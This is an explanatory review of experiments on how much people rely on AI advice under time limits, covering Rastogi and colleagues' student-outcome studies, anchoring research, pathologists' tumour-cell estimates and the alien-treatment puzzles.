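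In the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at every time level. This is encouraging because it suggests that extra time did not simply make them warier of the AI. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, considers 10% so low that it may be an error in the chart. The rate is less surprising given the second experiment, in which people agreed with 84% to 88% of the AI's high-confidence predictions.

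However, the flipped predictions were unusually easy to catch. The researchers made them by flipping predictions the AI had got right, so the facts pointed to the right answer and contradicted the advice. When a statistical model makes a real mistake, the facts are usually misleading. For example, a student with good attendance and no past failures may still fail, and someone who studies those facts for another 15 seconds will only become more confident that the student passes.

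The AI got seven of its 28 unaltered predictions wrong. Disagreement with the 28 stayed at 10% when people had more time, so there is no sign that time helped them find those errors. It could still have helped, because even if people had rejected those seven predictions 19 percentage points more often, disagreement over all 28 would have risen by less than five points, which would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size.

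The time levels were also short. The researchers chose them after a pilot study suggested that they ranged from the minimum people needed to a sufficient amount. Ten seconds is not long to read ten facts and a prediction, so the experiment may show the harm of hurrying people more than the benefit of reflection. It can't show whether a minute would be better than 25 seconds.

The experiment also varied more than decision time. Participants could answer whenever they liked, but they had to stay on the page until the time ran out. Afterwards, 15 of the 47 recalled frequently using all the time available, 24 occasionally, 6 rarely and 2 never. In the longer blocks, someone who decided within ten seconds had to wait longer, and could look again and change their answer. The improvement could have come from having enough time to finish thinking or from having to wait with the case in view.

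Collins, who works on the use of AI in financial decisions, also objects to the statistics. The paper reports only one test of the effect of time in this experiment, the result is barely significant, and Rastogi and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. They could have tested the effect in many ways, and they don't explain why they chose a straight line fitted to resampled data. Other researchers can't try the alternatives because the data are not public. These problems are common in the field. *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025) describes reading hundreds of such papers and finding open data for fewer than one in ten.

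Still, the researchers assigned the times at random and gave every participant all four, so neither personality nor the difficulty of the cases is likely to explain the trend. They also had reason to expect a rise, because psychologists attribute insufficient adjustment partly to time pressure, and a straight line is the most obvious summary of results at four evenly spaced times. In a different task, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure somewhat strengthened pathologists' anchoring on an AI's estimates. This makes the direction of the effect believable, but the estimate of 15 to 19 points no more precise.

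### When extra time raises accuracy

To work out when more time pays off, Rastogi and colleagues write the expected share of correct decisions as

*r*·*p* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *r* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *w* is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The first term counts the cases where the AI is right and the person follows it, and the second those where the AI is wrong and the person rejects its answer. In a later version of the formula that makes *r* and *w* depend on time, the printed equation omits the "1 −" before *w*, which would count accepting a wrong answer as a success.

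In the experiment, 1 − *w* was 48% with 10 seconds per decision and 67% with 25. The results don't give *r* separately, because the unaltered predictions include both right and wrong ones, so the table below assumes that extra time lowers acceptance of right advice from 90% to 85%.

| | 10 seconds | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (measured on flipped predictions) | 48% | 67% |
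| Right advice accepted (assumed) | 90% | 85% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is 60% accurate | 73% | 78% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is 85% accurate | 84% | 82% |

With the weaker AI, the extra time adds about five correct decisions in every hundred. With the better AI, it removes one or two. The change depends on a gain of 19 points where the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 points where it is right, and the two cancel out when the AI's accuracy is

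19 / (19 + 5) = 79%.

Below that, people do better with 25 seconds, and above it they do better with 10.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed loss. If extra time lowered acceptance of right advice by only one percentage point, it would improve decisions overall for any AI less than 95% accurate. If the loss were ten points, the limit would be about 66%. The steady rate of disagreement with unaltered predictions suggests a small loss, which favours more time. But real mistakes are probably harder to catch than flipped predictions. If extra time raised rejection of real mistakes by only five points and lowered acceptance of right advice by five, it would improve decisions overall only for an AI less than 50% accurate.

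Where extra time does help, it takes little of it to prevent a mistake. In the example with the weaker AI, spending 15 more seconds on each of 100 cases adds 25 minutes and prevents about five mistakes, or roughly five minutes per mistake. Ma and colleagues' discussion system took about 45 minutes per mistake prevented, though on a different task.

### Saving the time for uncertain cases

If more time helps when the AI is likely to be wrong and hurts when it is likely to be right, people should spend most of it on cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a company whose software flags suspicious invoices. The experts who check the invoices may get far more than they can study carefully, so the company has to decide which ones to give more time.

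Nobody knows in advance which predictions are wrong, but many AI systems estimate how likely they are to be right. The researchers therefore propose that the company allow the minimum time for predictions where the AI is confident and divide the remaining time equally among the uncertain ones. For example, with equal numbers of each and an average of 17.5 seconds per decision, people might get 10 seconds for confident predictions and 25 for uncertain ones.

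They prove that this rule is the best way to divide the time between the two groups, provided that more time never makes people less accurate when the AI is unsure and never makes them more accurate when it is confident. The proof is short because this condition already implies most of the conclusion. Extra seconds can't improve accuracy when the AI is confident, so they should go to the decisions where it is unsure.

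The condition is also stricter than necessary. The rule would still work if extra time improved decisions a little in both groups, as long as each second always helped more in the uncertain cases. Taken literally, the condition would even justify giving people no time for confident predictions, which would leave those decisions to the AI. Rastogi and colleagues advise against this in practice because an AI's confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) similarly argues for slowing people down only when the task is hard and the AI may be wrong.

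To test the rule, Rastogi and colleagues gave participants some information that the AI lacked. They trained a new model on seven of the ten facts, leaving out weekly study hours, hours spent out with friends and enrolment in extra educational support, which were three of the four most important. Participants saw all ten facts and again practised with an AI described as 85% accurate. They then judged 40 students. The AI had high confidence for 20 of them, meaning that it gave its prediction a probability of at least 75%, and low confidence for the other 20.

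The published study had five conditions:

- **Alone:** no AI, with 25 seconds per student.
- **Constant time:** AI predictions, with 17.5 seconds per student.
- **Random time:** AI predictions, with 10 or 25 seconds at random.
- **Time by confidence:** AI predictions, with 10 seconds when the AI was confident and 25 when it was unsure.
- **Time by confidence, explained:** the same, but participants could also see whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

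An earlier version of the paper reports results for the first four, with 176 participants.

| | Alone | Constant time | Random time | Time by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all cases | 61.5% | 62.0% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong | 59% | 36.8% | 34.2% | 40.4% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was confident | – | 88.1% | 87.9% | 84% |

The rule did not raise overall accuracy. All four groups were right about 61% of the time, and the AI alone was right 60% of the time.

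The second row shows the cases the rule was meant to improve. People who got 25 seconds for these cases did slightly better than people in the other two groups with AI advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). The gain over constant time was 3.6 points for 7.5 extra seconds. The first experiment's results imply a gain of about 7.5 points, although their wide interval also allows for 3.6.

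With 25 seconds for each of these students, people working without the AI were right 59% of the time, while people working with it were right only 40% of the time. Participants could evidently work out many of the answers, but a wrong prediction led them away from what they would otherwise have chosen. Measured from the constant-time group's accuracy, more time recovered only about a sixth of the loss.

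People's gains when the AI was right made up for this. Judging from the published figures, people working alone must have been right about 70% of the time when the AI was right and 50% when it was wrong. In the group with time by confidence, they were right roughly 80% and 33% of the time. Since the AI was right 60% of the time, the gain and the loss almost cancelled out.

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need time to move away from an anchor. The time-by-confidence group followed fewer of the confident predictions, although having only 10 seconds for each should have led them to follow more. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants had come to distrust the AI, which may have seemed worse than it was because they got long periods only for the predictions that were most often wrong and nobody explained why. If so, the rule changed both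 people's opinion of the AI and the time they had, and the two effects worked against each other.

The confident predictions may also have been too unreliable for the rule to work. They were right only 70% of the time, which means the uncertain ones were right only 50% of the time. Under the figures assumed in the earlier example, extra time helps whenever the AI is less than 79% accurate. By that standard, people needed more time in both groups of cases, and giving them less time on the confident predictions would have led to some wrong decisions.

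The fifth condition followed from the researchers' suggestion that participants should know why the times differed. But a label marking the AI's confidence as low might lead people to reject the prediction even without extra time, so this condition can't show how much the time contributed. According to Collins, overall performance was still much the same in every condition. Whenever people followed less of the AI's wrong advice, they also followed less of its right advice.

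### Is it a bias to follow a trusted adviser?

Collins's more basic objection is that the participants may have been behaving sensibly. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate and had chosen practice cases that confirmed it. Someone who believes this should follow the AI unless they have strong evidence against its answer.

The model itself shows how much difference the claim makes. An AI that is right 85% of the time multiplies the odds by 5.7, whereas one that is right 58.3% of the time multiplies them by only 1.4. To get from 1.4 to 5.7, the exponent has to be

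β = ln 5.7 / ln 1.4 ≈ 5.

A perfectly rational participant who believed what the researchers said about the AI's accuracy would therefore appear to have an extreme anchoring bias when judged using the AI's real accuracy. Agreement with the AI can't distinguish this participant from one who knew the real accuracy but stayed anchored on the AI's answer.

Collins (2026) argues in *The AI behind the curtain* that the misleading claim makes the results hard to interpret, because it gave participants good reason to trust the AI. But many people on Mechanical Turk take part in study after study, and those who have learned that researchers sometimes mislead them may not believe what they read about an AI.

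Rastogi and colleagues defend the accuracy claim as realistic. An AI often does worse in use than in testing because the new cases differ from the ones its developers used, and people may keep trusting the old figure. A better defence is that every participant got the same claim at every time level. The claim can therefore explain why people followed so many wrong predictions, but not why they followed fewer of them with 25 seconds than with 10. The effect of time might still differ for people who know the AI's true accuracy. They would have less reason to follow it, so there might be less over-reliance for the extra time to correct.

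Collins is right that the experiments don't show a bias. But rational people can over-rely on an AI too. Doctors who reason perfectly can still trust an AI too much if they were given an outdated accuracy figure. If people follow the AI because they overestimate its accuracy, the obvious solution is to correct that belief, which takes no extra time per case. Giving people more seconds is a better remedy if they know the AI's limits but don't finish checking its answers.

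Comparing participants with a rational decision-maker would help to separate these. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* describes a simulated rational decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the participants did, but picks the best occasions for it. If participants score well below this simulated person, they are bad at telling right advice from wrong. If the simulated person also scores poorly, the main problem is that participants follow the AI too often or too rarely overall.

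Studies that estimate how much weight people give AI advice have tended to find that they give it too little, which is the opposite of anchoring. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The model that best fitted their answers was closely related to the one Rastogi and colleagues use. In that model, the radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own reading of the case and treated the two as independent, although both relied on the same X-ray.

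Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found the same pattern among 377 laypeople (a "DGP" is a data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI reaches its recommendations). Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. Then they saw whether an AI classified the person as over 21 and could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, the exponent was 0.51 for the AI's recommendation and 0.78 for the participant's first estimate. Participants kept their first estimate in 79% of cases. Their final answers were right 66% of the time, while the AI was right 76% of the time. Half the participants had read how accurate the AI was, but they used its advice much as the others did.

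These results don't rule out anchoring in the student experiments. Participants in Kovach and colleagues' experiment had to give their own estimate before they saw the advice, which may have tied them to that estimate. In the student experiments, participants saw the AI's prediction from the start. This objection applies less to the radiologists' results, because many radiologists assessed the same patient with and without the AI at least two weeks apart.

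Kovach and colleagues also found that a single exponent describes people's behaviour poorly. Under the formula, people who are almost certain should hardly change their estimate when the AI disagrees, but they changed it the most. Those who had put the chance that a person was over 21 at 10% or less (2.5% on average) raised it to 32% when the AI recommended "over 21", while the formula with the fitted exponents gives only about 10%. Two other models, in which people move part of the way towards a belief that fits the AI's recommendation, matched the data better. An average exponent therefore doesn't show that the same people can give too little weight to an AI in most cases and too much in the few where they had felt sure.

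Collins suspects that if the AI in the student experiments had really been 85% accurate, researchers would have worried about people following its advice too little. That fits the break-even example, where people who used the extra time to reject more of the AI's predictions would have made slightly more mistakes at 85% accuracy.

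## Estimating numbers without AI: does more time weaken anchoring?

Rastogi and colleagues argue for giving people extra seconds on the assumption that people adjust away from an anchor gradually and stop too soon. Psychologists have tested this assumption with estimation questions about rivers, buses and house cats, and the evidence for it is weak.

### Why people stop too soon

Few people know the freezing point of vodka, but most know that water freezes at 0 °C and that vodka freezes at a lower temperature. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich use this example in a book chapter, *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*. They also ask when George Washington was elected president. Someone who can't remember may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work forwards.

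At each step, the person asks whether the current value is plausible. If it isn't, they change it and check again. Suppose someone thinks any year from 1783 to 1795 is plausible. Working forwards from 1776, they will stop at about 1783, although the middle of the range would be a better guess. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich conclude that adjustment falls short because people settle for the first plausible value unless they are able and willing to look for a more accurate one.

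On this account, extra time helps people who would otherwise have to answer before they reach a plausible value, but not people who have already reached one and are satisfied with it.

Epley and Gilovich also reported that people adjusted less when they were distracted and more when they scored high on need for cognition. These findings have not held up well. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reports three replications with 657 people. Anchoring was robust, and distraction, need for cognition and advance warnings did not change it. FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, also lists a 2021 study that found evidence against an effect of warnings.

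### When stopping early makes sense

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that people with limited time can sometimes do best to stop adjusting an estimate early. In their model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to their estimate. They always make the change if the new value seems more probable, and sometimes even if it seems less probable. The estimate can therefore move in either direction, but over many steps it tends to move towards what the person's knowledge supports.

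If the anchor is *a* and the person's knowledge points to *x*, the bias that remains after *t* steps is roughly

(*a* − *x*) · *r*^*t*,

where *r* is the share of the bias that survives each step. Each step also takes time, which has a cost *γ*. The best number of steps is the one that minimises the expected error plus the time cost, *γt*.

In this invented example, the anchor is 100, the person would estimate 60 from their knowledge alone, and each step removes half of the remaining bias. For simplicity, the errors in the table include only this bias, not random variation.

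| Steps | Estimate | Remaining bias | Total cost if a step costs 1 | Total cost if a step costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 21 | 26 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 12 | **22** |
| 3 | 65 | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 26.5 |
| 5 | 61.25 | 1.25 | **6.25** | 31.25 |
| 6 | 60.6 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 36.6 |

Someone with plenty of time should take five steps, which removes nearly all the bias. Someone in a hurry should stop after two, when their estimate is 70 and still biased towards the anchor, because a third step would remove 5 points of bias but take time worth 6 points.

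In this model, the first few steps remove most of the bias, so extra time should help rushed people much more than people who have already had a while to think. The effect also depends on whether people can leave early. Someone who chooses to stop after two steps gains nothing from a later deadline. But Rastogi and colleagues kept participants on the page until the time ran out, so they could not finish sooner by taking fewer steps.

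In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), Lieder and colleagues tested the model by penalizing people for taking time. Participants saw when a passenger reached a bus stop and predicted when the passenger's bus would leave. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some rounds they lost points for errors.

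The first experiment provided no anchor, so the researchers inferred each person's starting point from their answers. For the 24 people in the analysis, charging for time reduced the average adjustment from 51% of the distance to the right answer to 31%. In the second experiment, 43 people first said whether a passenger would leave before or after a given time, and that time served as the anchor. Charging for time reduced their average adjustment from 37% to 28%. Penalties for errors increased adjustment in both experiments.

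This is the best evidence that time matters, but it may not be evidence about anchoring. Lieder and colleagues calculated adjustment from how closely the predictions followed the actual departure times. People who were too rushed to take in when the passenger arrived would score badly on this measure even if they had not started from an anchor. Many probably were rushed, since when the reward fell by 30 points per second, a participant had nothing left to win after 3.3 seconds.

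The second experiment adds to this doubt. In the paper's example, the buses leave 20 minutes apart, so the low and high anchors are also 20 minutes apart. If people had started from these anchors and covered only about 30% of the distance to the right answer, their predictions would have been about 14 minutes later after the high anchor than after the low one, but they were only two minutes later. The anchors had some influence, but insufficient adjustment from them can't explain most of the error.

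### Evidence that fits the anchor

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) point out that the adjustment account doesn't explain why plausible anchors also influence people. If people adjust only until they reach a plausible value, an anchor that is already plausible should need no adjustment and cause no bias of this kind.

The main rival explanation, the selective accessibility model, grew out of their work. According to this model, people consider whether the anchor could be the right answer, which brings to mind evidence that fits it. Someone asked whether a river is longer than 4,000 km may think of the countries it crosses and the big cities on its banks, and then give a high estimate. More time won't necessarily correct this kind of anchoring, because people may spend it thinking of more evidence that fits the anchor.

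For some years, psychologists used both explanations. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), also by Epley and Gilovich, argues that people adjust from a starting value they came up with themselves and know to be wrong, but not from an uncertain value that someone else gives them. An AI's answer is usually of the second kind, so on this view extra time would not help people adjust away from it.

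Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The effect of accuracy motivation on anchoring and adjustment*, found that people do adjust from anchors they are given, but often don't know which direction to adjust in. If some people adjust up and others down, the average hardly changes. This problem is likely with AI advice too, since a user who doubts an AI's estimate may not know whether it is too high or too low.

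A number can also act as a hint. Lieder and colleagues note that when someone asks whether an unknown quantity is above or below a certain value, it is reasonable to assume they chose that value for a reason. Having more time does not by itself give people grounds to abandon that assumption.

### Four tests of extra time

The most direct test of the adjustment account is *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), published in *Meta-Psychology*. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total and found no effect of time on anchoring in any of them. They state that these are all the studies they have run on the question, so they did not select these null results from a larger set.

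| Task | People | Time allowed | Anchoring | Effect of time on anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the lengths of rivers | 180 | 2 minutes in total, or no limit | Strong | Not significant |
| Estimate distances between cities | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | Reversed | Not significant |
| Judge how many times the letter "b" appeared in a grid | 60 | 1 second each, or no limit | Not significant | Not significant |
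| Answer general-knowledge questions | 368 | 7 seconds each, or no limit | Strong | Not significant |

When the researchers pooled the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). This seems to rule out anything larger than a small effect, but three of the four studies are weak tests.

In the river study, the time limit reduced the median total time from 266 seconds to 124. But most people with the limit answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions, while almost everyone without it answered all 30. Both groups therefore spent similar time on each river, about 7 to 10 seconds with the limit and 9 without.

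The two middle studies used unusual ways of answering, because people can't type a number in a second or two. Neither produced normal anchoring, so neither could test whether extra time weakens it. In the city study, people clicked on a line from 0 to 1,300 km, and a higher anchor led to lower estimates. Röseler and colleagues compare this to visual illusions in which nearby values push a judgement away from them.

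The wording of the hints may be a simpler explanation. Each hint was a true statement that the distance was more or less than an anchor set 40% below or above the right answer. For a distance of 500 km, the hint would be "more than 300" or "less than 700". Someone who knew nothing else and picked the middle of the remaining range would answer 800 after the low anchor and 350 after the high one.

The letter study most resembles a yes-or-no decision with an AI, because people chose between the right number and a wrong one closer to the hint. The hints tended to do more harm under time pressure, as the adjustment account predicts, but the result was not significant (*p* = 0.10), and the researchers recruited only 60 of the planned 100 people. The grid also disappeared after two seconds, so people with unlimited time had nothing more to look at.

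The general-knowledge study is much the best of the four. One question asked for the top speed of a house cat. For five seconds, participants saw an example answer of either 11 or 48 km/h, which the researchers said came from another participant. They then took an average of 4.2 seconds to answer with the time limit and 9.9 seconds without it. The example answers strongly influenced both groups, and the extra time made no significant difference to that influence (*p* = 0.47). The example answers explained about 25% of the variation in answers that the other factors left unexplained, while the effect of time on anchoring explained less than 1%, and at most about 2% allowing for chance.

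This study has limits too. The researchers excluded 52 people who missed the seven-second deadline, which may have removed the people who most needed more time. Everyone could also start thinking while the example was on the screen.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Röseler and colleagues cite one in which time pressure strengthened anchoring when people judged the feelings of characters in stories, and another in which it made no difference to estimates of prices. None of the earlier studies was preregistered.

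Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the adjustment model. They would keep the idea of adjustment but assume that people can move back towards the anchor as well as away from it. Extra time could then lead to more adjustments without moving estimates further from the anchor. They concede that adjustment might happen too quickly for their studies to detect, though they think this unlikely. If it did, people would finish adjusting before the extra seconds that designers can offer, so the added time would make no difference.

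### What carries over to AI advice

Unlike the number on a wheel of fortune, an AI's answer usually deserves some weight, so moving away from it can make an estimate worse.

Suppose a person's own estimates are typically off by 10 and an AI's by 5, and their errors are independent. The best combination gives the AI a weight of

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8,

and is typically off by about 4.5. If extra time led the person to give both estimates equal weight, the typical error would rise to about 5.6, which is worse than simply accepting the AI's answer. A person who ends up close to the AI's estimate may therefore have weighed it correctly.

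Strack and Mussweiler's objection is especially relevant to AI, because an AI's wrong answers often look plausible. A person who adjusts an answer only until it seems acceptable would leave a plausible one unchanged, however much time they had.

The general-knowledge study resembles getting AI advice more than most anchoring experiments do, because the anchor appeared to be someone else's answer. Röseler and colleagues note that people tend to give other people's answers too little weight, and they see no reason why time pressure should change this.

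However, a person guessing the speed of a cat can only draw on memory, whereas a person with an AI's prediction usually has the case in front of them. Rastogi and colleagues' participants could spend the extra seconds reading about the student. The anchoring studies therefore don't contradict the rise from 48% to 67% in the share of flipped predictions that people rejected. But they make it more likely that people caught more errors by reading more of the facts, rather than by slowly adjusting away from the AI's answer.

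An experiment could separate these explanations by hiding the facts after ten seconds and giving some participants another fifteen seconds to think. If those participants rejected more of the wrong predictions than the others did, extra reading time could not be the reason.

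## Pathologists and puzzle solvers working under time limits

Much of the evidence on decision time comes from experiments that limit people's time. If people follow an AI more when they have to hurry, too little time is a cause of over-reliance, but this doesn't show whether giving people more time than they normally take would reduce it.

### Counting tumour cells in ten seconds

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for genetic mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. If the true share is lower and the pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists usually judge by eye, and they often disagree.

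In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, made this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI that showed its own estimate and marked the cells it had detected. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a real AI, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

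They measured the AI's influence with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist's final answer is 28%. The weight of advice is (28 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.4. If the true figure is 18%, the pathologist was right at first that the sample fell below the 25% threshold, but moving 40% of the way to the AI's estimate put the final answer above it.

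Wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct judgement about the threshold in 38 of the 560 decisions made with the AI (about 7%), and right advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in 29. So the AI did slightly more harm than good to these judgements, even though it reduced the experts' average error.

The 7% is a share of all decisions, so it looks small next to the over-reliance rates in other experiments. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 100 cases. Someone who accepts 14 of them, but would have made 8 of those 14 mistakes without the AI, scores 6% on this measure and 70% on the usual one.

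| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight of the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

These reversals were no more frequent under the time limit, but the final estimates in them were further from the truth. With only 19 cases in each condition, the researchers did not test this difference. It was 8 points, and the published standard deviations suggest a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

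The weights in the last two rows are coefficients from models that predict each expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. Experts' first estimates clearly counted for more than the AI's when there was no time limit, but the two counted almost equally when experts had ten seconds. The researchers fitted the two models separately and report no test of whether the coefficients differ. They also calculated a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, which rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the time limit (*p* = 0.017).

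That version ignores whether people move toward the advice or away from it. An expert who lowered an estimate from 20% to 15% after advice of 40% would have a weight of −0.25 on the ordinary formula but 0.17 on this one. Inconsistency alone therefore raises the weight, and people are probably less consistent when they hurry.

The models have a related problem, because the experts judged each image afresh for their final estimate, two weeks after the first. Even experts who ignored the AI would have changed some of their figures. If their first estimate was far off, their second would tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to the estimate of any roughly accurate AI. In the models, this shift appears as influence by the AI. The effect should be larger for the timed images, since hurried first estimates are less reliable. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown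 how much of the result this effect explains.

Experts also had good reason to lean on the AI more when they were short of time, because their own estimates were worse. Suppose the AI's typical error was 13 points and its errors were independent of the experts'. The best weight for its advice would then be

13.6² / (13.6² + 13²) ≈ 0.52 without a time limit, and 15.3² / (15.3² + 13²) ≈ 0.58 with one.

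That increase of 0.06 is about as large as the one the researchers observed. The calculation assumes a value for the AI's error, but other plausible values give a similar increase. Sensible experts would have behaved in much the same way, though the result may still be stronger anchoring under time pressure, as the researchers describe it.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On the scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). This would protect them from the AI's errors but also lead them to miss some of its good advice. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

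Everyone worked alone first and then with the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement that came with the AI. The fixed order matters less for the effect of the time limit, because the researchers randomised whether people began each round with timed or untimed images. But a countdown on every image differs from the usual pressure in a hospital, where pathologists hurry because they have many samples to get through and can still spend longer on a difficult one.

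### Alien patients

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* describes two experiments in which the right answer did not depend on expertise. Participants played doctors who had to treat as many sick aliens as possible. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules, such as giving tranquillisers for migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together. Some rules led to an intermediate symptom that participants had to work out before choosing a medicine.

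The AI recommended the best medicine for about 60% of the aliens. For another 20% it recommended a medicine that worked but treated fewer symptoms, and for the remaining 20% a wrong one. It explained its choice by naming an intermediate symptom, which people could check against the rules. The researchers counted accepting either a wrong medicine or a second-best one as over-reliance.

Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle, some had to answer before seeing it and could then revise, some had no AI, and some got a random mixture of the three. The time limit was mild, since people could continue after the 60-second countdown reached zero and the clock turned red.

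In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with clocks or without.

| | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Over-reliance, no clock | Over-reliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown at once | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Answer first, then advice | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
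| Random mixture | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Time pressure raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the advice immediately (*p* = 0.008). The increase was smaller among those who had to answer first, and there was no increase in the mixed group.

Scores barely fell under time pressure, partly because a second-best medicine earned half marks. A hurried person who confirms that the AI's medicine works but doesn't look for a better one is over-relying by the researchers' definition, but has still treated the patient. The hurried group also treated far more patients. At 76 seconds per puzzle, a person completes about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns about 12 points. At the hurried group's 41 seconds, a person completes 29 and earns nearly 22 points. In a crowded emergency room, the faster pace might be better, provided the extra mistakes are not dangerous.

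The first experiment, with 159 people, found no such clear effect. Each person worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a clock. Among those who saw the advice immediately, over-reliance was 56% with a clock and 51% without one (*p* = 0.13). There seems to have been no clear effect because people who had worked with a clock kept up the pace after it disappeared.

### People who over-rely consistently

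The researchers split participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted bad advice. A person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half, with or without time pressure. Only the group that over-relied less did better with the AI than both the AI alone and people working alone.

This is partly true by definition, since people who accept more wrong answers will usually score lower. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten.

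The two groups also seemed to need different interfaces when time was short. On hard puzzles in the mixed condition, over-reliers scored 55% when they saw the advice at once and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the advice at once, so forcing everyone to answer first may waste time. These comparisons were exploratory, though, and probably rest on a couple of dozen people in each group.

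Personality questionnaires given before the task, including one on need for cognition, did not reliably predict who would over-rely. In a follow-up with the same kind of puzzles, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave people wrong advice on two "probe" puzzles and checked whether they took it. This identified over-reliers with more than 90% accuracy. When the researchers then chose the form of assistance to suit each person, over-reliers became more accurate, while the others did about as well as before.

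For over-reliers, the main adjustment was to withhold recommendations when the AI was uncertain. The system also had information about puzzle difficulty that a real system would have to estimate. A hospital could give doctors wrong advice during training to see who accepts it, but could hardly do so with real patients. Swaroop and colleagues expect the tendency to over-rely to vary with the task and perhaps with the day, so a single test might not remain valid for long.

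### What people do when time runs short

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023), people gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. Having less time to look at the case before that answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and having less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it.

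This makes sense if hurried people give whichever answer takes the least work. That would be the AI's answer if they see the advice from the start, or their own if they have already committed to one. The alien puzzles fit this account, since the time limit had its largest effect on people who saw the advice from the start.

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites luggage screening as a case where people relied less on automation when time was critical. In two laboratory experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some had a highly reliable automated aid, some had an unreliable one and some had none. Time pressure worsened the performance of people without an aid. It also worsened the performance of people who received the aid's advice before the inspection, but not of those who received it afterwards.

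Neither experiment found that time pressure improved performance. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so following it more often should have helped them. Under time pressure, they may not have followed it more often, or their own judgement may have worsened enough to cancel the benefit.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used a different search task and found that people with an automated aid searched less of a simulated medical image when time was short. This suggests that they accepted the aid's advice with less checking.

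More reliance does not have to mean more over-reliance, however. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and gave a first answer. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition program, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer without seeing the photographs again.

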